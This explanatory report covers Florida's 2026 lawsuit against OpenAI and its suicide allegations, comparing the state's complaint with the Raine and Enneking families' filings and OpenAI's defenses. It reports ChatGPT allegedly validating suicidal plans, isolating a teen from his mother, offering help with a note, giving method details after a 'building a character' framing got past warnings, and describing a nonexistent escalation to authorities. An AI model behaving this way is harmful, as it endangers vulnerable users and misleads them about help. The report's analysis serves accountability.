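# Suicide allegations in Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT

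## What is Florida's lawsuit, and where does it stand?

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of marketing a dangerous product as a safe one. Among other dangers, it alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people, including a 16-year-old boy, to kill themselves. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, brought the case, and no state had sued the company before, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures.

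By early December 2026, the case had produced only one significant reported ruling, which concerned only which court should hear the dispute. No judge or jury in the case has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

(Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.)

### The parties and the court

ChatGPT is a program that replies in conversational language to whatever a user types, says aloud or uploads. It runs on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to produce plausible next words. People use it through a website or an app, and OpenAI offers free and paid versions. The company often replaces the underlying model. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) lists models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, the flagship when Florida sued. It links several of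 the people it names to an earlier model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state repeatedly points to the memory feature, which carries details from past conversations into new ones, and to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of truth or safety.

The state is suing Altman and five OpenAI organizations. The organizations are the nonprofit parent, the main for-profit company, and three other companies that, according to the state, own the technology, run the subscriptions, or own the company that runs them. The state alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production, and it wants the court to hold him personally liable.

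Florida filed the lawsuit in Highlands County, in the state trial court for the Tenth Judicial Circuit. To justify that choice, the state alleges that ChatGPT has thousands of users in the county and millions across Florida, including "tens of thousands" under 13. The state cites no source for these figures.

A complaint opens a lawsuit by stating what the plaintiff alleges, and any proof comes later. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case, and if that fails, both sides exchange evidence and may go to trial. Near the start of the complaint, Florida's lawyers say they have personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They allege everything else, including every account of a death, "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff has good reason to think true but has not witnessed. The state took its longest account of a suicide from a family's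 lawsuit in California, and the shorter ones from another family's suit and a CNN report.

This case also differs in kind from the ones those families brought. In a wrongful-death suit, a dead person's family or estate makes a private claim against someone it holds responsible. Here the only plaintiff is the attorney general's office, which says it is acting in the public interest, partly under the state's consumer-protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). The private law firm Keller Postman appears alongside the state's own lawyers. The case is civil, so OpenAI and Altman risk monetary liability and court orders. A separate state criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The attorney general's press release about the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against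 OpenAI*, described that investigation as ongoing.

### How much of the complaint is about suicide

Florida's complaint against OpenAI runs to 83 pages and 309 numbered paragraphs. Orlando Weekly reported that it opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, and that the state's lawyers reply "Not so" to the page's phrase "Built with safety in mind."

The state first mentions suicide in paragraph 5 of the complaint, where it alleges five harms. Among them are that "vulnerable people have been encouraged into suicide", that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, and that it humiliated professionals who relied on it. The main passage on suicide is in paragraphs 77 to 91, which cover the danger to minors. The first ten set out studies and expert opinion about teenagers and chatbots, on subjects from self-harm to dependence. The last five concern 16-year-old Adam Raine.

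The state then turns to shootings and other killings and returns to suicide only in paragraph 99, which lists six cases as examples of ChatGPT "fueling violence". Two of the six, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, died by suicide and harmed nobody else. A third man killed his mother and then himself. The two suicides are oddly placed in this list, and a reader skimming the headings for "suicide" would miss them.

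The accounts of Raine, Enneking and Shamblin fill about three pages in all. For comparison, the state gives nearly nine pages to Altman's career and management, from complaints by colleagues at his first company to his brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023. Other parts of the complaint cover:

- unreliable answers, such as invented court cases that lawyers then cited to judges, and wrong tax advice;
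- the Florida State University shooting and the killing of two University of South Florida students, in both of which the state alleges that the perpetrator consulted ChatGPT;
- the collection of personal data from children without their parents' consent;
- research that the state reads as showing weaker thinking and memory in people who lean on chatbots;
- OpenAI's alleged haste in testing GPT-4o before its release.

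In its legal claims, the state mostly groups suicide with other self-harm and violence. For example, it alleges that ChatGPT's suggestions about "self-harm or violence" have led to "several deaths in Florida", without separating suicides from killings. The only deaths that the complaint expressly places in Florida are the four killings at the two universities. The state also alleges that Florida minors have harmed themselves after using ChatGPT in the belief that it was safe, but it does not describe a case.

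Florida uses the suicide allegations more as evidence for its other claims than as a separate claim. A court could rule for the state on children's data, for example, without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

### The ten counts

Florida's lawsuit has ten counts, or separate legal claims, each of which can succeed or fail independently. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) and six are under other law. All name OpenAI and Altman as defendants except the ninth, which names only OpenAI.

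| Count | Legal claim | What the state alleges, in brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | FDUTPA: unfair practices | OpenAI offers a dangerous product, open to children, without adequate age checks, testing or warnings. |
| II | FDUTPA: unconscionable practices | Users, including children, face take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product whose safety OpenAI misrepresents. |
| III | FDUTPA: deceptive practices | OpenAI presents ChatGPT as safe, capable and human-like while knowing of its dangers and errors. |
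| IV | FDUTPA: children's data | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without proper notice or parental consent. |
| V | Negligence | The defendants failed to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. |
| VI | Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded a great danger, including the danger of suicide. |
| VII | Strict liability: design defect | Ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. |
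| VIII | Strict liability: failure to warn | The defendants never told users that it might do so. |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". |
| X | Public nuisance | The conduct in the other nine counts harms health and safety across Florida. |

Under the definitions the state cites, a practice is *unfair* if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. It is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A practice is *unconscionable* if the consumer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favored the other side. Under *strict liability*, the maker of a dangerously defective product can owe damages even if nobody proves that it was careless. A *design defect* is a danger created by a product's design, and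 *failure to warn* means that the maker did not tell users about dangers it knew of or should have known of. A *public nuisance* is conduct that unreasonably harms the health, safety or rights of the public at large.

In Counts V to VIII, the state pleads that the defendants' conduct was a proximate cause of harm to Floridians, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone liable for it. Any dispute over what led to a particular death in the suicide allegations would have to be argued under those counts. The deception claim in Count III depends on what OpenAI told consumers and what it left out. On its face, the state's definition of deception does not require proof that ChatGPT caused anyone to die.

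Count IV, which shaped the first months of the case, is an unusual state-law claim based on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. Florida argues that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice and therefore violates Florida law, rather than suing under COPPA itself.

### What the state is asking for

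Florida wants money and court orders. Uthmeier said at a press event that OpenAI should be "opening up their checkbook" and changing the program, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA. "Willful" is broader here than in everyday speech, because it includes cases where the defendant should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, even if it didn't. The state gives no total and does not say what it would count as one violation, which would largely determine the total. If a judge counted one violation for each affected child under 13, and there were 20,000 of them (a number chosen only to fit the state's "tens of thousands"), the maximum would be $200 million. Counting each conversation would make it far higher, while counting each advertisement might make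 it too small to matter much to OpenAI.

On top of penalties the state seeks:

- damages, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused, and treble damages, which multiply that loss by three;
- a ruling that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance;
- a permanent ban on the practices that the state calls unlawful, including misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
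- a permanent ban on collecting data from children under 13 unless OpenAI notifies parents, gets their consent, lets them review the data and protects it;
- attorneys' fees and the cost of the investigation.

Nothing on the list mentions suicide. For instance, the state does not ask the court to make ChatGPT refer users at risk to a helpline or end a conversation in which someone describes a plan to die. A judge could require such changes only by spelling them out under the general ban on unlawful practices.

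### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case from state court in Highlands County to federal court within weeks. This step, called removal, is available to a defendant if a federal court could have heard the case originally, for example because it depends on federal law. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that OpenAI based the removal on the COPPA allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* presented the move as a fight to keep the case away from a state jury.

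Florida's lawyers seem to have expected this. They wrote in the complaint that they were suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida", disclaimed any federal claim, and repeated the point in Count IV. On July 10 the state asked Cannon to send the case back and to make OpenAI pay the costs and fees resulting from the move to federal court.

Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on September 10 that she gave two reasons. First, a federal court does not have jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims merely because they rest on a violation of federal law, in this case COPPA. Second, "complete preemption" does not apply. Under that doctrine, Congress has taken over some subjects so thoroughly that even a claim pleaded under state law counts as federal, but Cannon held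 that COPPA does not have this effect on Florida's claims.

The ruling was a procedural win for the state. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a decision about which court should hear the consumer-protection claims. The merits of those claims and all of the state's allegations about suicide are for the Highlands County court to decide.

### The September motion for an injunction

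Back in state court, Florida raised the stakes. On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the lawsuit is still going on. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, sets out what the state wants the order to do:

- stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
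- stop the company from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and its habit of prolonging conversations.

The first two requests go well beyond the June complaint, in which the state asked for limits on data from children under 13 but did not ask the court to keep all minors off ChatGPT or to halt work on new models.

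The state's evidence has also changed. Stan lists incidents that the state cites, all involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. They include a breach of Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, adds that some of the intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge. None of this was in the complaint. The closest it came was an old remark by Altman that an AI able to hack into computer systems was a reason to be nervous about the technology.

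The state also tries to use OpenAI's own warnings against it. Altman has talked publicly about slowing AI development, and Uthmeier invited him to join the request. Stan quotes the state's lawyers as writing of the defendants, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, quotes the state calling OpenAI's technology a "reckless, unacceptably risky product".

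Suicide has become less prominent in the lawsuit. It is not among the incidents in Stan's list, and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the whole lawsuit as one about young people whom ChatGPT spurred to "crimes and acts of violence". Only the requests about minors, first-person language and prolonged conversations still relate to suicide. In June the state blamed those same features for drawing vulnerable users, especially young ones, into treating ChatGPT as a friend. An order on those points, unlike one on new models, would therefore address the conduct behind the suicide allegations.

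A temporary injunction is hard to get. Florida courts generally ask whether the party seeking it is likely to win its case, whether that party faces harm that money cannot repair later, and whether the order would serve the public interest. The request to halt new models looks like the part of the motion most open to challenge, because it rests on hacking incidents while the complaint is about how OpenAI sold a chatbot to consumers. The request about minors is much closer to what the state originally pleaded. Even if the judge granted the whole motion, the ruling would be provisional and would not be a finding that ChatGPT caused a death.

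### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December, no press report had described a written opposition from OpenAI, a motion to dismiss the state's complaint, or a hearing or ruling on the injunction. Some of these may be on the Highlands County docket but unreported. The lawsuit was about six months old, and the parties had spent much of that time arguing over which court should hear it.

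OpenAI has shown part of its likely defense in other cases. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a "product." The first argument does not apply neatly to suicide. The second would directly challenge Counts VII and VIII, in which Florida says that ChatGPT is a product under the state's strict liability law.

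## What does the state say happened to Adam Raine?

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. He had used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. He is the only minor whose suicide Florida describes in its complaint, which devotes five paragraphs to him. Every quotation from his chats in those paragraphs comes from a wrongful-death suit that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has decided the question in a reported ruling.

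Florida's lawyers copied most of the family's account accurately, but they overstated one serious point, about the suicide note. Their claim that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" is also hard to reconcile with the family's own evidence. They left out OpenAI's response to the family, which had been on file for six months.

### The state's five paragraphs

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's wish to die. According to the office, ChatGPT told Adam it would not try to talk him out of his feelings when he voiced suicidal thoughts, and praised his plan when he described one. The office also alleges that a few hours before he died, ChatGPT presented his wish to die as an understandable response to his life.

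The state also alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam instructions, helped him with planning and a suicide note, and discouraged him from letting other people see his distress. According to the state, ChatGPT told him how to hide an injury after he asked whether anyone would notice it. He also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to.

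The state's footnotes cite numbered paragraphs of the family's first complaint, the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), so readers can check the allegations against it.

| What the state alleges ChatGPT did | Where the family alleges it | How well the two match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to talk him out of his feelings | ¶49, on March 24 | Closely. Adam had told it about a suicide attempt. |
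| Helped him plan his death | ¶¶57 and 59, on April 6 | Mostly. The family quotes the praise for his plan but summarizes much of the conversation. |
| Wrote his suicide note | ¶62, on April 10 | Poorly. The family alleges an offer to help write one. |
| Told him how to hide an injury | ¶49, on March 24 | Closely. |
| Asked him not to leave a sign of his plan | ¶53, on March 27 | Closely. |
| Presented his wish to die as understandable | ¶67, on April 11 | Closely, but both versions omit the end of the reply. |

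The state alleges that ChatGPT went "so far as to write his suicide note for him." In the passage it cites, ChatGPT asks Adam whether he would like to write his parents a letter, and offers to help with all of it, after he says he doesn't want them to blame themselves. The Raines do not allege there that he accepted or that ChatGPT produced any text. They also give two dates for the offer, April 10 in one place and five days before his death in another. According to a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer, there was no note at the scene. Such an offer to a suicidal 16-year-old is alarming by itself, and by exaggerating it the state has made its claim easy for OpenAI's lawyers to challenge.

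Florida's complaint also omits part of ChatGPT's final reply, which affects how the reply reads. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, a longer version of the family's case filed in October 2025, quotes more of what ChatGPT told Adam that night. After the passage that Florida uses, ChatGPT asked him to talk before he did "anything final" and asked what he was feeling at that moment. The Raines read this as another way of keeping him engaged. The part they quote contains no crisis referral, meaning a reply that points a user at risk to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person. Still, a judge who had only Florida's version would not know that ChatGPT made any attempt to slow him down. The longer complaint had been public for seven months when Florida sued, but the state cited only the first one for Adam's chats.

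The state also alleges that ChatGPT "did not simply respond to Adam" and that it volunteered information that would help him die. The state's design-defect count depends partly on such volunteered suggestions, but the example it gives, advice about hiding an injury, answered a question Adam had asked. The Raines give better examples, alleging that ChatGPT gave him technical information he had not requested and offered more on his last night.

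To show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act this way, the state quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, praising a model for how much it can do "with less guidance". Brockman was describing GPT-5.5's ability to work out what an unclear problem requires. OpenAI released that model a year after Adam died, and the remark is not evidence of how the company designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

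### How his use of ChatGPT grew

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Adam's parents say he first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to confide in it. He started using it regularly in September 2024 for subjects including geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late fall he was telling it about his loneliness, his anxiety, and the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him from January.

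They allege that Adam then told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. Florida does not explain that the injury he asked about hiding came from one of these attempts.

His parents say that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, up from less than an hour in December. They say 67% of his conversations included mental-health themes. ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

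His parents also present more evidence than the state does that ChatGPT drew him away from other people. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything. On March 27, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise not to open up to her for now. Minutes later, it offered to help him think through whom he could safely tell, or to keep the matter between him and ChatGPT.

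Some of the replies the Raines quote were better. On March 10, ChatGPT told Adam that he was describing suicidal ideation (thinking about or planning suicide) and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. After the third attempt, it warned him that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. His parents argue that this was far less than the situation required.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI had plenty of warning. The company has moderation software that scores messages and images for signs of self-harm. They say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April, yet the system never ended a conversation. His last photograph, which showed preparations for his death, got a self-harm score of 0%.

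The Raines present these figures as OpenAI's own records but do not explain how they obtained them so early in the case, before the two sides would normally exchange evidence. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so the family's lawyers may have run the chats through it themselves. If so, the scores would show what the software could detect, and the family would still have to prove what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

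The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam. This figure is weaker because it doesn't separate harmful replies from helpful ones. A reply that gave him the name of a suicide helpline could have added to the total.

### The alleged changes to OpenAI's rules

The main addition in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* concerns OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which since 2024 it has called the Model Spec. The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened the rules on self-harm twice before Adam died:

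- From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines listed self-harm among the kinds of inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
- On May 8, 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines. The new rules told ChatGPT to let users in distress feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and to provide crisis resources where applicable. They also told it not to "change or quit the conversation".
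- On February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it in a section on risky situations, where it told ChatGPT to try to prevent imminent harm. The same version still stated that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

The Raines call this a deliberate trade of safety for engagement. They argue that ChatGPT could not keep talking about self-harm, as instructed, without encouraging it.

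The passages the Raines quote do show a shift toward having ChatGPT stay in the conversation, but it is less clear that OpenAI ever had the total ban on discussing suicide that they describe. The 2022 rule covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a teenager who confides that he feels hopeless is not obviously asking for such content. The Raines also allege elsewhere in their amended complaint that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, which seems to conflict with the claim that OpenAI had dropped its refusal rule.

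One way to reconcile the two is that OpenAI still wanted ChatGPT to refuse to give suicide instructions but no longer wanted it to refuse to discuss suicide. If so, many of the worst replies to Adam broke OpenAI's rules, which would suggest that its safeguards (the training, filters and procedures meant to stop harmful answers or direct a user to help) failed, more than that OpenAI told ChatGPT to behave that way. The family could still argue that telling ChatGPT to keep talking made the failure likely.

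The timing is suggestive at most. The Raines allege that Adam's use "skyrocketed" after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. But their comparison of hours starts in December, two months before the change, and by their own account ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January. An adolescent whose condition was getting worse might also have used ChatGPT more under any rules.

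Florida uses none of this in its five paragraphs on Adam. The omission is surprising because a written decision to change the rules would be better evidence about design than Brockman's remark.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

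OpenAI relied heavily on Adam's history. It said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it. His parents' complaint partly supports this, as it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI added that he had reported getting information about suicide from another AI service and a website.

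OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It said he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him. This is OpenAI's account of what a distressed teenager wrote, and it does not establish what the people around him saw or did. In one such episode in his parents' complaint, he told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had not commented on it.

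OpenAI's misuse defense drew the most attention. The company argued that if anything could be said to have caused the death, it was Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Futurism reported that OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said Adam had disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company also cited a limit on its liability.

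OpenAI's main position is that ChatGPT was not a cause of Adam's death, and misuse is its fallback argument. The weakest part of the misuse argument seems to be the claim that the use was "unforeseeable". OpenAI had written detailed rules for what ChatGPT should do when a user talks about suicide, so it expected such conversations. The age requirement may help OpenAI more if it can show that Adam's parents never consented, although the family will reply that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age.

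In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI said that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming everyone else for the death, including Adam himself for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. In a fuller version of the statement, reported by Malik, Edelson also accused OpenAI of ignoring the changes to the Model Spec and of having no explanation for what ChatGPT told Adam in the last hours of his life.

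The family had already addressed the disguise argument in its first complaint. Adam did once get past a warning by telling ChatGPT that he was "building a character", but his parents allege that ChatGPT had given him the idea by volunteering that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. In the same message, it said it was there for him if his reasons were personal. His parents also quote several messages in which he told ChatGPT outright that he was going to kill himself that night, and an excuse about fiction cannot explain how it handled those.

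### Did ChatGPT ever refuse?

Florida alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate in Adam's discussions, even though his mental distress was clear." This claim is well supported if it means only that ChatGPT never broke off a conversation about suicide. The Raines allege the same thing, and OpenAI's reported defense, that ChatGPT kept referring Adam to help, is compatible with it. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the family sued, an OpenAI safety employee told the New York Times that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep talking while directing the user to a helpline, because users find it jarring when it cuts them off.

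The family's own evidence shows that ChatGPT sometimes resisted, although most readers will take the sentence to mean that it never did. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Adam's parents acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers about methods, although they call these "perfunctory". They say that it answered his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out for help, and that in the exchange about the fictional character it "initially resists" and provides crisis resources before it gives way. Adam's father also told the Times that he saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, particularly when his son had asked for specific information, according to the Oman Observer.

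Both sides accept that ChatGPT made referrals, but they disagree about how many there were and how useful they were. In their *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all", even in a first exchange. That allegation and OpenAI's count can both be true. If there were close to 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, about 270 of the 377 flagged messages would have received none.

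The total also doesn't show when the referrals came. A hundred in the winter and few in April would differ greatly from a hundred spread evenly over the seven months. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. What followed each referral also matters. In the exchange about a fictional character, ChatGPT gave Adam the information he wanted within a message or two of the referral, so the referral offered little protection.

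Florida would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Adam toward help but never stopped the conversation and sometimes gave him harmful information. That allegation would still be damaging, and OpenAI would find it harder to rebut by counting the times ChatGPT referred him to help.

### What the chat logs can settle

In its public statement, OpenAI objected to the selection of messages but did not claim that the Raines had misquoted them. The quoted messages are therefore the most reliable part of the story. They include the offer to help with a letter, the advice about hiding an injury and the request not to leave a sign for others to find. The Raines summarize other exchanges in their own words, including much of the planning on April 6, and the full transcript could make those exchanges look better or worse. For instance, they attribute a romanticized phrase to the April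 6 conversation without showing whether Adam or ChatGPT used it first.

Other allegations are inferences that no transcript could confirm, such as that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to make Adam dependent on it, or that the February rule change led him to use it more. Internal emails, test results and usage data would be better evidence on both points, and the family would have to get them from OpenAI. The logs also cannot show whether anyone at the company ever looked at a flagged message.

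OpenAI and Adam's family mainly disagree about what caused his death. OpenAI points to his years of suicidal thoughts, other sources of information and requests for help that Adam said people ignored. The family blames what Edelson called "months of encouragement from ChatGPT", in a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone who is already suicidal may also be the person whom encouragement harms most. OpenAI's evidence about his history, if accurate, makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT was the only cause, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed. Neither side can prove from the chats alone what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

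## What does it say about the other people who died?

Besides Adam Raine's suicide, Florida's lawyers describe four other cases relevant to the suicide claims. Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, both in their twenties, died by suicide in the summer of 2025, and their families say ChatGPT encouraged them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Sam Nelson died from a combination of drugs that ChatGPT allegedly told him was safe. Only Enneking's and Shamblin's deaths are suicides that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. No reported court ruling has found that ChatGPT caused the death in any of the four cases.

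The state gives each of them only a few sentences.

| Person | Paragraph | How he died | Source the state cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joshua Enneking | 99 | Suicide | Thirteen paragraphs of his mother's wrongful-death complaint |
| Zane Shamblin | 99 | Suicide | A CNN report from November 2025 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 99 | Killed his mother, then himself | None |
| Sam Nelson | 67 | A combination of drugs | A Futurism article about his parents' lawsuit |

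### Joshua Enneking

Enneking was 26 and lived in Florida, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Hit With 7 Lawsuits Alleging ChatGPT Coached Users to Suicide*. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* reports that he also died there. His mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI in California. A 2026 order from the Superior Court of California names her and Shamblin's parents among the families who asked to have their cases coordinated.

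The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT "manipulated" Enneking into suicide, insulted him, and gave him tips on obtaining the means. It also alleges that ChatGPT said it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, and then did not. The office doesn't give his age, mention that he was a Floridian, or say whether ChatGPT ever gave him a crisis referral.

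His mother's lawyers describe a longer process in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. They say that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT extensively over several months, and that it affirmed his feeling that there was no other way out. They say he died in August 2025 and that the model was GPT-4o.

Attorney General James Uthmeier has publicized ChatGPT's description of Enneking as "a pathetic excuse for a human being" more than any other line. The state quotes it without the message that came before. The state's word "readily" hints that Enneking had asked for the abuse, but the lawyers don't say so. If he did ask, ChatGPT was going along with a suicidal man's contempt for himself. That is dangerous, but it is a different failure from attacking him unprompted, and the difference matters to the state's design-defect count.

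### Was there anyone to escalate to?

Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*, from the Christian group Focus on the Family, gives more detail than the state does about what ChatGPT told Enneking about getting help. Citing his mother's suit, it reports that he asked ChatGPT what kinds of messages would lead to a "human review", and ChatGPT replied that it would alert the authorities if a user communicated "imminent plans" with specifics. According to the suit, he gave it many specifics on the night he died and told it each time he completed a step, but it alerted nobody.

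The channel to the authorities that ChatGPT described almost certainly did not exist for suicide cases. OpenAI set out its policy in a blog post on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued and the month Enneking died. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also covered the post. According to the passage quoted by Techdirt, when OpenAI detected users who were planning to harm other people, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. But OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases".

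After the Raines sued, eWeek reported that ChatGPT had no way to alert relatives or mental health professionals, and that OpenAI was still exploring one-click messages or calls to emergency services, friends or family.

It is less clear whether any person at OpenAI would have read Enneking's messages. Tech Justice Law says "there was no human review system". That is too broad if it means no review of any kind, since OpenAI said later that month that it had reviewers for threats to others. The Raines allege that OpenAI could flag messages for human review but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. Both families could be right if OpenAI had the technology and staff for human review but did not use them for suicidal users.

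The evidence better fits the explanation that ChatGPT told a suicidal man about an escalation system that OpenAI had never built. Florida's wording, that ChatGPT said it would escalate "and then it didn't", suggests instead that an existing system failed. The first explanation is at least as damaging, because a product that describes a nonexistent rescue procedure to a person who may be counting on it is much harder to defend than a safety system that sometimes misses a case.

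ChatGPT probably made the procedure up. The answer sounds plausible because many therapists and helplines contact emergency services when someone is in immediate danger. Florida's lawyers don't list it among ChatGPT's unreliable answers or use it in their fraud count. To use it in that count, they would have to persuade the judge that an answer generated by ChatGPT counts as a statement by OpenAI.

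In quoting ChatGPT's reply, Daily Citizen puts the words "to harm themselves or others" in square brackets, which normally marks an editor's addition. If ChatGPT referred only to "imminent plans", its answer may have been roughly true of threats to other people but false of suicide. Either way, it would have been misleading to someone who had been discussing his own suicide.

Enneking's lawyers call his last messages "a clear cry for help". That is an inference about his state of mind, but it seems more likely than the alternative, that he asked what triggers a review in order to avoid one. He then gave ChatGPT the details it had said would bring a response, and according to his lawyers he did so for hours.

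The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier making a different criticism, that OpenAI "never alerted authorities" to Enneking's plans. This assumes that a chatbot company should report suicidal users to the police, which is contested. Techdirt argues that holding companies liable for such cases leads to more surveillance and less privacy for everyone. Some people might also stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they expected the police to come. The state could avoid that dispute by arguing only that ChatGPT should not have promised help that nobody was going to send.

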